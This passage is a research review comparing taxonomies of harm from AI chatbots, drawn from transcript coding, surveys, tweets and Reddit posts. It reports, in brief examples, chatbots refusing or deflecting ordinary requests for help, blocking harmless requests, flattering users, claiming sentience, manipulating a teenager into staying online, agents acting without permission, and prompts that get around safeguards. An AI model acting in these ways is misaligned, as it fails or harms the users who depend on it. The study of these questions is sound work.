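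The data were 114 conversations from 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, excluding those that were only fictional role-play. The conversations come from the same collection of donated chats that Chu and colleagues used, so the two studies are not independent evidence about these products. Three to five people coded each conversation, and the researchers kept a label if a majority agreed. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and allows the number of coders to vary. The median alpha was 0.76 across the 36 categories where they could calculate it. The other 13 categories were all harms that never appeared in the final data.

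At least one reliance behavior appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, and at least one harm appeared in 10.5% (12 conversations). This gap supports the decision to code reliance and harm separately, since a researcher who counted every sign of reliance as harm would have reported six times as many harmful conversations.

Nguyen and colleagues stress that no single behavior proves overreliance, and that combinations such as dependence, deference and distress deserve more attention. The 63.2% therefore does not mean that most of these users rely on their chatbots too much. The most widespread behavior was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, as when one user asked a chatbot about its life as a spy. The most frequent was sharing details of one's private life, as people do with a confidant.

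The separation is also incomplete, because the list of harms includes "dependency" and "attachment" while the list of reliance behaviors includes "emotional dependence." The researchers' finding that emotional dependence often occurs together with dependency therefore partly reflects this overlap. One of their examples of dependency and attachment is a woman who thanks her chatbot for making her feel better, which many people would call a benefit. A stricter list of harms would have produced a figure below 10.5%. However, users may also suffer harms that they never mention to the chatbot, which transcripts would not show.

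### Single replies or whole conversations

Suppose a companion chatbot writes "I'm always here for you" to someone who has had a bad day. This reply counts as caring under AC-VRT and matches none of Zhang and colleagues' thirteen behaviors. Now suppose the user has canceled plans with friends every weekend for two months, and the chatbot has sent the same reply each time. A coder who judges the replies one at a time will find no harm, because each is kind, but together the replies have rewarded the user for withdrawing.

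Even when the categories stay the same, the results also depend on whether researchers count conversations or messages. Reliance behaviors appear in 63.2% of Nguyen and colleagues' conversations but in only 9.8% of the users' messages, and five conversations contain 61% of those messages. A longer conversation is more likely to contain at least one coded message, so a study of long chats will report a higher share of conversations with the behavior even if people behave no differently. Researchers should report both figures and the length of the conversations.

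Showing a coder more context differs from coding a longer unit. Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 recode a fifth of their dialogues with 4, 8, 12 and 16 earlier messages in view, and the labels barely changed. A coder needs little context to recognize a follow-up question. The researchers could see the decline in questions only by comparing the labels across weeks.

Researchers so far have little material that could show how dependence develops. Screenshots are usually too short. The conversations in AICompanionBench contain seven messages on average. Donated chat histories can be much longer, but many are not. In Nguyen and colleagues' initial group, half of the donors whose files had usable dates had histories that covered less than about two and a half hours.

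Coders also find it harder to agree on events that unfold over time. Only two of Nguyen and colleagues' categories had an alpha below 0.60: distress after a conflict with the chatbot (0.58) and compulsive return to it (0.53). Both require a coder to connect a message with something that happened earlier. Compulsive return appeared only once in the dataset, since the text of a chat does not show how often someone opens the app at night.

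Coding longer units of conversation also reduces users' privacy. To detect growing dependence, a company would have to keep and analyze months of intimate conversation, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that it could use the results to keep people engaged. They suggest responding mildly to signs of dependence, such as by having the chatbot ask users for their own judgment before offering one, because a false alarm could disrupt a relationship that helps someone.

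Even a complete conversation history would not establish whether the chatbot caused harm. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines harm as leaving someone worse off than they would have been without the chatbot, or with a more responsibly designed one. To test for harm in this sense, researchers would have to compare similar people who use different chatbots or none.

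## A taxonomy built with people who had been harmed

Chat transcripts seldom show what happens to users after they close the app. For *From Lived Experience to Insight*, Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2025) instead surveyed 283 American adults who had struggled with their mental health and said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. They then held workshops with seven more people who had experience of mental health problems. In the researchers' view, earlier taxonomies such as DeepMind's rely on well-documented risks and treat psychological risks as a small part of a longer list.

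### The survey

The survey ran from July to September 2024 and was limited to people who had needed help with their mental health, such as medication, counseling or peer support. About 96% of participants came from UserTesting, a website that pays people for feedback on products. Each participant could describe up to three incidents, and the researchers analyzed 290 incidents from 279 people.

Few of the incidents involved companion chatbots. ChatGPT accounted for 70%, and Replika and Character.AI together for 8%. Participants had most often been looking for advice (56%) or doing research (40%), so the survey covers everyday uses that studies of companion transcripts leave out.

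The harms varied widely in severity. In about half of the incidents, participants noticed little or no effect on their daily lives. At the other extreme, one participant had suicidal thoughts for days. The effects lasted more than six months in about 8% of incidents.

Participants first described each incident in their own words, answering separate questions about the situation, what the chatbot did, how this affected them and for how long. They then saw checklists of 15 behaviors and 12 impacts, with room to add others. Two researchers coded about a quarter of the responses without a fixed list of categories, and four researchers refined the categories. The finished taxonomy has 19 behaviors and 21 impacts. Some of them, such as existential crisis and withdrawal from other people, came from the coding and were not on the checklists. But the researchers adapted the division into behavior,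 impact and context from a definition of risk by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

### Behavior, impact and context

| Part | Categories | Groups, with the number of categories in each |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot behavior** | 19 | Harmful or inappropriate content (7); manipulation and psychological control (3); violation of trust and safety (3); inappropriate delivery (6) |
| **Psychological impact** | 21 | Relationship with AI (5); user behavior (4); negative emotions (5); identity and self-perception (4); psychological safety (2); mental health (1) |
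| **Context** | 15 | The individual (5); psychological context (5); context of use (5) |

Chandra and colleagues describe some categories as especially common, though they do not report how many incidents fall into each. The common behaviors include irrelevant or incomplete answers, emotional insensitivity, and "persuasive behavior", in which a chatbot presses its own version of events on the user. The common impacts include distress and over-reliance. Participants' contexts often included their emotional state at the time and a wish for personal advice.

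One participant's case shows how context, chatbot behavior and impact are connected. The participant, who was going through withdrawal, asked a chatbot for help with alcohol abuse at night, a time that tended to trigger the drinking. The chatbot refused to help and gave a robotic reply that pointed to a suicide hotline. The participant compared this to having typed "i am suicidal" into Google, and felt alienated and foolish for asking. Chandra and colleagues call this impact "loss of individuality", the sense that the chatbot does not recognize a person's particular needs.

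A coder who saw only the reply might have marked it as safe, since referring a person in crisis to a hotline is a common precaution. To see the harm, the coder would also have to know what the participant needed and how the reply felt to them.

### Why context needs its own dimension

A chatbot gave one participant with an eating disorder diet plans and calorie counts, which are useful to many people. The participant followed the advice to eat less and came to harm. In another incident, a chatbot left key information out of a job seeker's résumé. Most people would have found this annoying, but for this person it triggered a depressive episode and days of suicidal thoughts. In a list of chatbot behaviors, the second incident would appear under incomplete information, beside many trivial ones.

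The impact can also differ in kind. When a participant with anxiety asked about medication, the chatbot refused to answer and recommended seeing a doctor. This was denial of service, the same category of behavior as in the alcohol case, but the participant mainly reported frustration and worse anxiety. Another participant felt existential dread at how quickly a chatbot could do research, although the chatbot had done nothing wrong.

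Context also explains contradictions in the list of behaviors, which includes both human-like and machine-like replies, and both excessive positivity and excessive negativity. Complaints about human-like replies came particularly from people using chatbots for companionship, while complaints about machine-like replies came especially from people who wanted advice about their wellbeing or struggles in their lives. These details give developers more usable guidance than the list alone, from which they would learn only that chatbots should sound neither like people nor like machines.

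Separating behavior, context and impact also helps coders, because they can record all three instead of choosing one. When a companion chatbot tells a fifteen-year-old that it will be sad if he logs off, coders can record manipulation as the behavior and his age as part of the context. If he later says he felt unable to leave, they can add loss of agency as the impact.

However, everyone in the survey reported harm, so it cannot show that a behavior that hurts one person leaves another unharmed. Chandra and colleagues illustrate the role of context with fictional stories based on the responses. In one pair, a chatbot makes harmful suggestions to John and Leah. It tells John, who is upset after an argument, to express his anger more directly. He dismisses the suggestion and loses trust in the chatbot. It tells Leah, who already struggles with her body image, to restrict her diet, and she sinks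 further into despair. These stories explain the idea but are not evidence for it, and they don't isolate the effect of context because John and Leah receive different suggestions.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison by keeping the replies the same. They put questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another language model then rated each reply's safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a user with a detailed profile. Replies that scored about 5 ("safe") for the generic user scored 5 to 6 for users with few vulnerabilities, but only about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users. The highly vulnerable users faced several problems at once, such as debt, illness and isolation.

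A language model assigned these risk scores, and Kempermann and colleagues did not validate them against human ratings, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Its direction is more credible because it was the same for all three models and both subjects.

Context can also change what a chatbot writes. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) tested chatbots with simulated users. Users with mania or psychosis tended to elicit a different pattern of risky chatbot behavior than users with depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder, and the pattern also varied with the user's intent. So a vulnerable user may receive a worse reply and also be more easily hurt by it.

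Recording context takes work, and some schemes leave it out. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) covers eight behaviors, such as claiming to be conscious or promising to support the user's beliefs regardless of the evidence. Its researchers chose them partly because a coder can identify each one from a single reply. This approach suits behaviors that are hard to justify with any user, but it would work badly for a hotline referral, which may save one person and alienate another.

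### Overlaps between the parts

The three parts overlap. The definition of persuasive behavior includes making users doubt their own perceptions, which is an impact. Language counts as disrespectful if the user perceives it that way, so a coder with only a transcript would have to guess. One student's remark about being "too addicted" to a chatbot for schoolwork illustrates a context (the user's sense of control), although over-reliance is listed as an impact. Chandra and colleagues agreed on the categories through discussion and did not measure whether independent coders would apply them the same way.

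The taxonomy partly covers the complaint "She's been a stranger since the update". Its categories of behavior include inconsistency, and one participant reported a chatbot that switched between emotional support and robotic replies, which made it unreliable as a companion. A coder could label the complaint with this behavior, the impact of distress, and the context of seeking companionship, but the taxonomy has no category for the company's decision to change the chatbot.

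### What the workshops added

The seven workshop participants belonged to an advisory board on technology and mental health. They met the researchers for three one-hour sessions between August and October 2024.

In the first session, participants looked for gaps in published lists of AI harms and commented on the draft behaviors and impacts. Chandra and colleagues then revised the taxonomy but do not itemize the changes. In the second session, participants chose the pairs of behavior and impact they thought most important to prevent. The researchers asked for comments on the behaviors and impacts in both sessions, but apparently not on the list of contexts, which is the most original part of the taxonomy.

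In the third session, participants considered context through a branching story about Alex, a man with anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder who asks a chatbot for ways to cope. On one branch, the chatbot suggests talking to a loved one, which reminds Alex of past trauma involving his parents. On another, it recommends therapy that he cannot afford. Participants placed colored notes on the story to mark what the chatbot should never do, what it could do differently and what Alex could do differently.

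Their main recommendation was that when a user mentions a mental health problem, the chatbot should first respond with empathy, then ask about the person's situation and goals, and only then offer advice. It should also be clear about what it can and cannot help with. Other recommendations cover calming a crisis, directing people to suitable help and helping users form realistic expectations.

Asking questions first is a sensible response to the evidence on context, because a chatbot cannot allow for circumstances it has not been told about. But it may not be enough, since Kempermann and colleagues also tried adding as many as five facts about the user to each question, and this did not fully close the gap between the generic and the personal safety scores. A chatbot that asks its own questions might do better, but they did not test one. It would also collect more of the intimate information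 that DeepMind's researchers worried about.

Some of the other advice is hard to reconcile with the survey. A referral helped alienate the participant with alcohol abuse, and another participant complained that a chatbot suggested therapy they could not afford. More empathy might comfort someone like Alex, but one participant became attached to ChatGPT because it sounded like a friend, and felt uneasy afterwards. The recommendations identify decisions developers need to make, but do not settle when a referral or a warm reply is right.

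### Recollections as evidence

The survey included only people who reported harm, so it cannot show how common such harm is, even among chatbot users with mental health problems. Chandra and colleagues asked participants how often the same impact occurs in the general population, but participants could only guess. The finished taxonomy leaves out likelihood.

Payment may also have attracted people who did not qualify. The researchers stopped recruiting through the survey site Prolific because most submissions failed to meet the criteria despite its filters. Some people on UserTesting may have exaggerated an experience to take part, though the researchers had to exclude only four participants' responses entirely.

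The accounts are also recollections, and attaching screenshots or a link to the conversation was optional. Participants said they felt the impact immediately in 83% of incidents. Slow harms are harder to notice and to trace to a chatbot, so the survey probably underrepresents them.

People may also fail to recognize a harm while it is happening. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analyzed 185 reports collected by a support group, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners and others who knew a user. Reports from the second group were 38 percentage points more likely to describe a loss of insight, meaning that the user could not recognize their own delusions or illness. People may also be more likely to report on someone else when the case is severe, which could explain some of the difference. Chandra and colleagues heard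 only from users, so they would have learned about reinforced false beliefs mainly from people who had since come to doubt those beliefs.

Short recollections are also hard to code. The clinicians coding the reports for Morrin and colleagues agreed perfectly on deaths by suicide, but their kappa for the presence of delusions was only 0.52. Many accounts did not include how firmly the person had held a belief.

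Chat histories can be used to check people's memories. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 users whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them. The researchers also interviewed many of these users, whose accounts matched the logs. The match is encouraging, but the sample was small, and several of the cases had already attracted journalists. The logs also show details that nobody could remember reliably, such as how often the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient (in 21% of their messages).

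People can recall events that don't appear in logs. In the companion transcripts that Nguyen and colleagues coded, only one of 117 instances of harm, a divorce, concerned the user's wider social life. Survey participants, however, described strained family relationships and withdrawal from other people.

The best reason to accept the accounts is that Chandra and colleagues wanted to identify kinds of harm, not measure how common they are. One credible account of a hotline referral that alienated someone is enough to justify a category, however common or rare this is. A random sample of 283 chatbot users might have included few people with anything to report. Morrin and colleagues similarly defend their reports as "preliminary signal detection".

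For building a taxonomy, a varied sample matters more than a representative one, and this sample was narrow. It included nobody under 18, hardly anyone whose main language was not English, and few people describing companion chatbots. Everyone had a history of mental health problems, so the taxonomy may also lack harms that mostly affect people without such a history.

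## Ethical principles and a US risk framework applied to social media posts

Chandra and colleagues heard only from people who answered a survey about harm. Social media posts come from many more people, who write about chatbots without a researcher asking them to. Two teams have compared such posts with existing lists: the main principles of AI ethics and the characteristics of trustworthy AI in a US government framework.

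### Tweets from ChatGPT's first months

For *ChatGPT in the public eye*, Cohen, Khavkin and colleagues (2024) collected 368,359 English-language tweets posted between 13 February and 4 June 2023. They searched for ChatGPT or GPT-4 together with words such as "great", "fake", "wrong" and "dangerous". After they removed duplicates and tweets with no engagement, 178,416 remained.

The team began by using ChatGPT to name the topics in about 2,000 of the most popular tweets, rather than by searching for ethical principles. ChatGPT then merged the resulting 62 topics into five and sorted every tweet into one of these or into "other".

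| Topic | Share of tweets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns | 28.2% | ChatGPT is impressively good at making up falsehoods |
| AI in various industries | 14.7% | It gives better tax advice than many professionals |
| Ethics | 13.6% | It advises women to be more feminine by wearing make-up |
| Comparison and advancement of AI | 13.4% | It could soon replace Google |
| Functionality | 12.2% | It is good at rewriting text |
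| Other | 17.8% | An advertisement for digital collectibles |

About 42% of the tweets fall under the two critical topics, concerns and ethics. The sample overrepresents criticism of ChatGPT because the tweets were found with search words such as "bad" and "dangerous", so this figure can't be applied to all tweets about ChatGPT. An automatic classifier rated only 52% of the tweets under concerns and 42% of those under ethics as negative. These negative tweets make up about a fifth of the sample.

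The researchers first found the topics, then compared them with transparency, privacy, accountability and fairness, the four principles that a 2022 literature review had found to be the most debated in AI ethics. Fairness appears most clearly. One user complained that ChatGPT told jokes about men but refused to tell one about women, and blamed left-wing bias. The complaint about make-up comes from the opposite direction, but it is also about fairness.

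The evidence for the other principles is weaker. The tweet that illustrates transparency is mainly a complaint about "woke bias", so a coder could just as well put it under fairness. Cohen and colleagues found accountability only "partially" reflected. Their example is a tweet by someone who loved ChatGPT but was terrified of putting it in charge, because people who make mistakes can usually be held legally accountable. They name privacy among the prevalent concepts but quote no tweet about it. They did not count tweets for each principle, so readers cannot tell which was rarest. The reported kappa of 0.76 between ChatGPT and the researchers does not show this either, because it mainly measures agreement on which tweets were critical and which were general.

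The larger topic, concerns, mostly falls outside the four principles. Users complained about invented references and bland, predictable answers. Some asked whether ChatGPT would destroy human originality or replace people in political lobbying. Cohen and colleagues point out that scholars had already written about some of these issues but had not made them central. They conclude that public discussion of AI ethics is broadening. Some of their evidence is weak. They interpret "good bad ugly", a prominent phrase under concerns, as evidence of complaints about offensive language, but it more likely comes from posts offering "the good, the bad and the ugly" of ChatGPT.

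Another explanation for the match between the ethics topic and academic principles is that academics wrote many of the tweets. Cohen and colleagues looked up who wrote the 50 most popular tweets in each topic. Academics and media commentators were prominent under ethics, while creative professionals and laypeople were more prominent under concerns. The researchers believe academic ideas have spread to ordinary users. The higher engagement with tweets about ethics fits this view but does not show who engaged with them.

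These results cover the spring of 2023, so the complaints about ChatGPT's invented references describe the versions available then. The average tone of the tweets became more positive in mid-May, apparently because people were comparing ChatGPT favorably with Bard, Google's new chatbot. The researchers did not check whether the people tweeting had used ChatGPT.

### Seven characteristics as categories for Reddit posts

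A framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) clearly covers invented references, which do not fit the four principles. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (NIST, 2023) is voluntary guidance for organizations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (NIST, 2023) defines seven characteristics of trustworthy systems. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) turns these characteristics into categories for the problems that Reddit users report.

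| Characteristic | Meaning | Share of reported risks | Example from Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Works accurately and consistently for its intended use | 58.4% | Legal testimony cites articles that do not exist |
| Accountable and transparent | People can get information about the system and its outputs | 16.4% | A user can open Gemini only through the app store |
| Secure and resilient | Withstands attacks and unexpected events | 9.3% | Gemini agrees that eggs are dairy if the user insists |
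| Safe | Does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | 6.4% | ChatGPT suggests turning off a website's security feature |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Addresses discrimination and harmful bias | 4.5% | ChatGPT implies that a user's cancer was their own fault |
| Privacy-enhanced | Protects anonymity, confidentiality and control of one's data | 3.9% | Gemini users who refuse training on their data lose their chat history |
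| Explainable and interpretable | People can understand how the system works and what its output means | 1.2% | A user would rather not know ChatGPT's "true form" |

The researchers collected top-ranking posts and their comments from 51 Reddit forums, posted between ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and 1 June 2025. They dropped duplicates, posts that named none of the seven chatbots studied, and comments of ten words or fewer. This left 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments, which contained 32,302 reports of problems. For each report, GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI language model, extracted the chatbot, one of the seven characteristics, a short description and a supporting quotation.

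To test the model, the researchers coded 200 entries themselves and settled their disagreements. The model assigned the same characteristic as the researchers to 87% of the entries, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76. Overall agreement was good, but the test provides little evidence about the rare categories. If the sample resembled the full data, only two or three of the 200 entries concerned explainability and about eight concerned privacy.

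### Why reliability comes first

Li and colleagues conclude that users worry most about basic performance failures and less about the ethical issues that dominate technical research. In their view, a chatbot has to be dependable before users will consider whether it is fair or transparent. NIST similarly treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI.

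The ranking also reflects which problems people can see. A programmer notices at once when generated code does not run, but may never learn that a company has misused a conversation. Of the 51 forums, 31 are devoted to AI, including some for programmers, where people often discuss broken code. Many reports in the largest category, such as complaints about poor images or weak web searches, raise no ethical issue.

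The official names can also mislead. Outages, usage limits and similar problems account for more than 60% of the reports in "Secure and resilient", though the name suggests hacking. "Accountable and transparent" includes confusing prices and the Gemini user's trouble opening the app.

### Differences between chatbots

Li and colleagues compared the number of reports in each category with the number expected if every chatbot attracted the same mix of complaints. The table lists the differences too large to be easily explained by chance.

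| Chatbot | More reports than expected | Fewer reports than expected |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Safe; fair; explainable | Secure; valid |
| Gemini | Privacy; valid | Safe; secure |
| Claude | Secure | Privacy; fair |
| DeepSeek | Secure; privacy; accountable; fair | Valid; safe |
| Llama | Valid; secure | Fair; safe; explainable; privacy |
| Qwen | Valid | All other categories |
| Mistral | None | Safe; explainable |

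The researchers call these patterns "risk fingerprints". They describe the mix of complaints about each product, not how often its users have problems. DeepSeek has fewer reliability reports than expected, but that could be because people posted so much about other issues, such as where their data went. Claude has more reports than expected under "secure", largely because of unstable service.

The statistical test also assumes that reports are independent. On Reddit, one outage can fill a thread with complaints, so some of the differences are probably less certain than they look. Li and colleagues advise reading the differences as indications of direction, not as evidence of causes.

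### What fixed categories make possible

Top-down coding allowed Li and colleagues to compare seven products using the same categories. Another team could apply the NIST characteristics to a different website or a later year and compare its proportions with theirs, if it collected and coded the posts in a similar way. This would be harder with the "concerns" topic, because ChatGPT created it from one set of tweets. Repeating the procedure on tweets from 2026 might produce a topic with the same name but different contents.

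Official categories also connect complaints to policy. For example, Gemini users complain about losing their chat history if they refuse to let Google train on their data. NIST's account of privacy includes people's ability to consent to disclosure, so this complaint directly concerns a stated aim of the framework. Li and colleagues recommend that companies separate the chat history and training settings, and suggest that the US Federal Trade Commission could classify tying them together as a deceptive practice.

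A fixed list can even help researchers notice new concerns. Cohen and colleagues could describe complaints about banality as a departure from established AI ethics only because they had four principles to compare them with. But which concerns look new depends heavily on the list. Invented references seem new compared with those four principles, but under the NIST characteristics they belong to the largest and most basic category.

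Comparisons over time require stable definitions, and NIST is revising the framework. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Li and colleagues filed environmental damage under "safe" and discrimination under "fair". If the new version defines either characteristic more narrowly, a later study could find a lower share for it even if people complain about the same things. Researchers should state which version they used.

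### Concerns that are forced into a category or lost

Li and colleagues' own examples show the main weakness of top-down coding. Their instructions required the model to use one of the seven characteristics, even where none fitted. One commenter complained that people support chatbots like rival teams, as they do with iPhone and Android. The model classified this as a fairness risk, although the commenter did not accuse any chatbot of unfairness. Another user reported that ChatGPT had estimated their IQ at 180 to 200. The model classified this as "explainable and interpretable", although the obvious worry is flattery.

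Some categories also combine opposite views. A complaint that Llama is censored counts as a safety risk, and so does a comment praising Mistral for being "very uncensored". If a company loosened its filters, complaints about censorship might fall while reports of violent or sexual content rose, and the total for safety might barely change.

Forcing a complaint into a category can change its meaning. One Reddit user compared an update to watching a friend being "slowly lobotomized", much like the complaint "She's been a stranger since the update". Li and colleagues classified the Reddit complaint under "safe", as a case of emotional overreliance. That label makes the user's attachment the problem and leaves out the company's decision to change the chatbot. The researchers have a subcategory for unclear changes between versions, under "accountable and transparent", but classifying the complaint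 there would leave out the user's grief.

Other concerns are spread across more than one category, which makes them hard to see. Complaints about how chatbots moderate content appear under fairness (0.39% of all reports), transparency (0.42%) and security (0.17%). Together they are nearly as common as all the reports about explainability, but the main results don't list them separately. Reports of chatbots helping students cheat appear under both fairness and safety.

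Fixed categories can also leave out a concern. One user asked whether ChatGPT would destroy human originality, and Cohen and colleagues captured the question because they drew their topics from the tweets. If they had allowed only their four principles as categories, it would have had no place in the results. A coder using the NIST list might have put it under "valid and reliable", next to complaints about repetitive text, and so treated a worry about human culture as a product defect.

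Li and colleagues reduced the problem by also grouping the model's short descriptions from the bottom up. Without that step, the split over moderation would not be visible. Another simple remedy is to let coders answer "none of these" and to publish a sample of the posts that get that answer. If there are many such posts, the list may fit badly, but someone would have to read them to check, since the "other" group in the Twitter study also included advertisements.

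## A taxonomy built from 575,000 Reddit posts

In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) had a language model build categories from complaints in 18 months of Reddit posts, instead of sorting the complaints into an official list. The researchers, most of whom work at Google, counted fears as well as events, so a post in their dataset may describe a risk rather than a harm.

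### From posts to categories

The team first labeled 124 posts by hand and used them to write instructions for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, an inexpensive Google language model, on recognizing posts about harm from AI. They used Gemini with these instructions on posts from active Reddit forums in May and June 2026 and kept the 1,000 forums with the highest share of such posts. From these forums they collected 5.7 million posts, without comments, dated January 2025 to June 2026. They discarded posts of fewer than 50 words, and Gemini classified about 575,000 of the rest as concerning harm.

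Gemini then summarized each post and extracted a few short concepts from the summary, such as "API token leaks" or "sycophancy and excessive agreement". It merged similar concepts in batches of 200 until 43,000 remained. The researchers gave it the 20,000 most common concepts and asked for a two-level hierarchy. Gemini produced 12 categories with 47 subcategories and wrote a definition for each. Finally, it read the full posts and assigned each one to every category that fit. The process cost about $3,500.

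Leaving out the 23,000 rarest concepts is a weakness in a method meant to catch new harms early, because a new harm is rare at first.

### The categories that concern chatbots

The taxonomy covers AI in general, including self-driving cars, robot vacuums, the pay algorithms of delivery companies and lending apps that harass borrowers.

| Category | Share of posts | Examples that concern chatbots |
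|---|---|---|
| User frustration | 45% | Minor annoyances; limits on paid plans |
| Hallucinations and inaccuracies | 16% | Invented facts; ignored instructions |
| Psychological distress | 14% | Dependency; grief over a companion; mental health crises |
| Technical failures | 14% | Forgetting earlier conversations |
| Platform governance | 14% | Blocking harmless requests; sudden changes to a service |
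| Privacy violations | 13% | Exposing personal information; training on users' data |
| Bias and unfairness | 12% | Few; mostly gig work and recommendation systems |
| Financial harm | 11% | Unexpected bills |
| Autonomous agents | 9% | Acting without permission |
| Misleading content | 8% | Exaggerated claims about what AI can do |
| Cybersecurity | 2% | Prompts that get around safeguards |
| Intellectual property | 2% | Plagiarism |

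The shares add up to about 160% because a post can belong to several categories. For example, a complaint about a chatbot inventing a tax rule would count as hallucination and probably also as frustration. Frustration accompanies complaints of every kind, which helps explain why it ranks first. Rowe and colleagues consider many frustration posts routine product complaints and a low priority for policymakers.

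The shares may also be somewhat too high. Each category's total is the exact sum of its subcategories, so any post with two labels in the same category would have been counted twice.

Half of the posts about psychological distress (40,959 of 82,024) express general anxiety about AI, such as the fear of losing a career, so the 14% figure for this category does not mean that chatbots distressed one in seven of the people who posted. Dependency accounts for 19,100 posts, grief over a companion for 8,477 and severe mental health crises for 5,393.

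The privacy posts also mix fears with events. One person had used a chatbot as a therapist for intrusive thoughts and later deleted the account, but was still terrified that the chats would leak. The person did not report that any had leaked.

A post can have several labels, which helps with cases that earlier schemes handled badly. For example, the post by someone who told a chatbot about a divorce and now gets ads for lawyers can go under both exposure of personal information and surveillance. But the taxonomy has no category for a chatbot that manipulates its user. When a companion chatbot tells a fifteen-year-old that it will be sad if he logs off, the closest label is dependency, which fits only if he has trouble stopping.

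### Comparison with the MIT AI Risk Repository

To see what their taxonomy missed, Rowe and colleagues compared it with the MIT AI Risk Repository, whose categories Rao and colleagues had preferred for sorting developers' risks. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues compiled the repository from existing lists of AI risks (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024). Their search produced 17,288 records, of which 43 were suitable, and experts later suggested another 31. By March 2026 the repository contained 1,725 risks from these 74 documents. It keeps growing, and its *Repository Update* (2025) describes the addition of nine documents and about 200 risks.

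Slattery and colleagues began with DeepMind's 2022 taxonomy and changed it wherever risks did not fit. They added categories for security flaws, races between developers and AI that pursues its own goals, among others, and arrived at seven domains with 24 subdomains. The 74 documents include three of DeepMind's lists as well as Stahl and Eke's, so the repository is not independent of those taxonomies. One researcher coded each risk, and Slattery and colleagues have not tested whether outsiders would choose the same categories. Anyone who uses the list should record names rather than numbers, because fraud is 4.3 in the paper but 4.2 on the project's website, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*

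The table shows how well the Reddit taxonomy covers each subdomain. The percentages are the shares of earlier frameworks that include it.

| MIT domain | Fully covered | Partly covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination (63%); toxic content (33%); unequal performance across groups (16%) | – | – |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy (56%); security flaws and attacks (34%) | – | – |
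| Misinformation | False information (37%); loss of a shared reality (16%) | – | – |
| Malicious use | Disinformation and surveillance (51%); fraud and targeted manipulation (37%) | Cyberattacks and weapons (60%) | – |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use (33%) | Loss of human agency (34%) | – |
| Society, economy and environment | Inequality and worse jobs (44%); devaluation of human work (32%) | Governance failure (27%); races between developers (21%) | Concentration of power (41%); environmental harm (38%) |
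| Safety and failures | Lack of capability or robustness (56%) | AI pursuing its own goals (49%); lack of transparency (30%); dangerous capabilities (26%); risks from interacting AI systems (7%) | AI welfare and rights (3%) |

The average framework covers only eight of the 24 subdomains. Overreliance, the one closest to companion chatbots, appears in just a third of them.

The Reddit taxonomy fully covers 13 subdomains, partly covers eight and misses three. Two researchers made these judgments from the names and descriptions, and agreed on 21 of the 24 before discussing the rest.

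The missing subdomains are mostly abstract or concern society as a whole. Rowe and colleagues found posts about them, but too few to form a category. They explain that people on Reddit write about their own lives, and over 70% of the posts describe harm to the poster. The filter probably contributed too. The researchers accepted a hypothetical harm only if the poster clearly expressed distress, which would have excluded a calm argument that AI gives a few companies too much power. The absence of these subdomains is therefore weak evidence that Reddit users don't care about them.

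Rowe and colleagues also name four concerns that they found on Reddit but not in the MIT list: unfair pay algorithms for gig workers, training on users' data without consent, the burden of premature AI adoption at work, and grief over companions that companies discontinue. However, their own comparison links most of these to entries in the MIT list, which are less specific. They match gig work with inequality and worse jobs, and training without consent with the devaluation of human work. They also match exaggerated claims about AI, under which they found many of the workplace complaints, with races between developers.

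Only grief has no match in the comparison. A coder could file it under overreliance, which the MIT list defines to include emotional dependence. But that label would leave out the company's decision, as it did when Li and colleagues' model applied it to the complaint about a "lobotomized" friend.

### Grief over discontinued companions

The subcategory's full name is "Grief from AI Companion Discontinuation or Persona Drift", so it covers personality changes as well as shutdowns. A complaint such as "She's been a stranger since the update" now has its own category, although a post containing only those words would have been too short for the dataset.

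The 8,477 posts make up about 1.5% of the dataset, and more than half come from three forums about ChatGPT and Character.AI. Some posters write as if someone had died, while others sound more like dissatisfied customers. One insisted they didn't want an "AI friend", but missed the old model's tone and thought users should be able to choose it. So probably fewer people are mourning than the label suggests.

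Endings come up more often in forums devoted to relationships with AI. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, read 500 random posts from five such forums and found that 10% discussed an ending. Their two coders agreed well (kappa 0.82), perhaps because it is easier to recognize an ending than to decide what kind of harm it caused. They also counted users who chose to leave, who showed more closure. People who thought a change could be reversed often got stuck trying to repair their companion.

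Other evidence suggests that such losses differ from ordinary disappointment with a product. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), users expected to mourn their AI companion more than any other technology, and only a pet ranked higher. They did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). The same paper also describes an analysis of what people wrote after real changes. Replika's removal of erotic role-play in 2023 led to more sadness and more signs of poor mental health than OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4 models with GPT-5. In both cases, posts suggesting poor mental health came more often from users who wrote about the chatbot as someone they were attached to.

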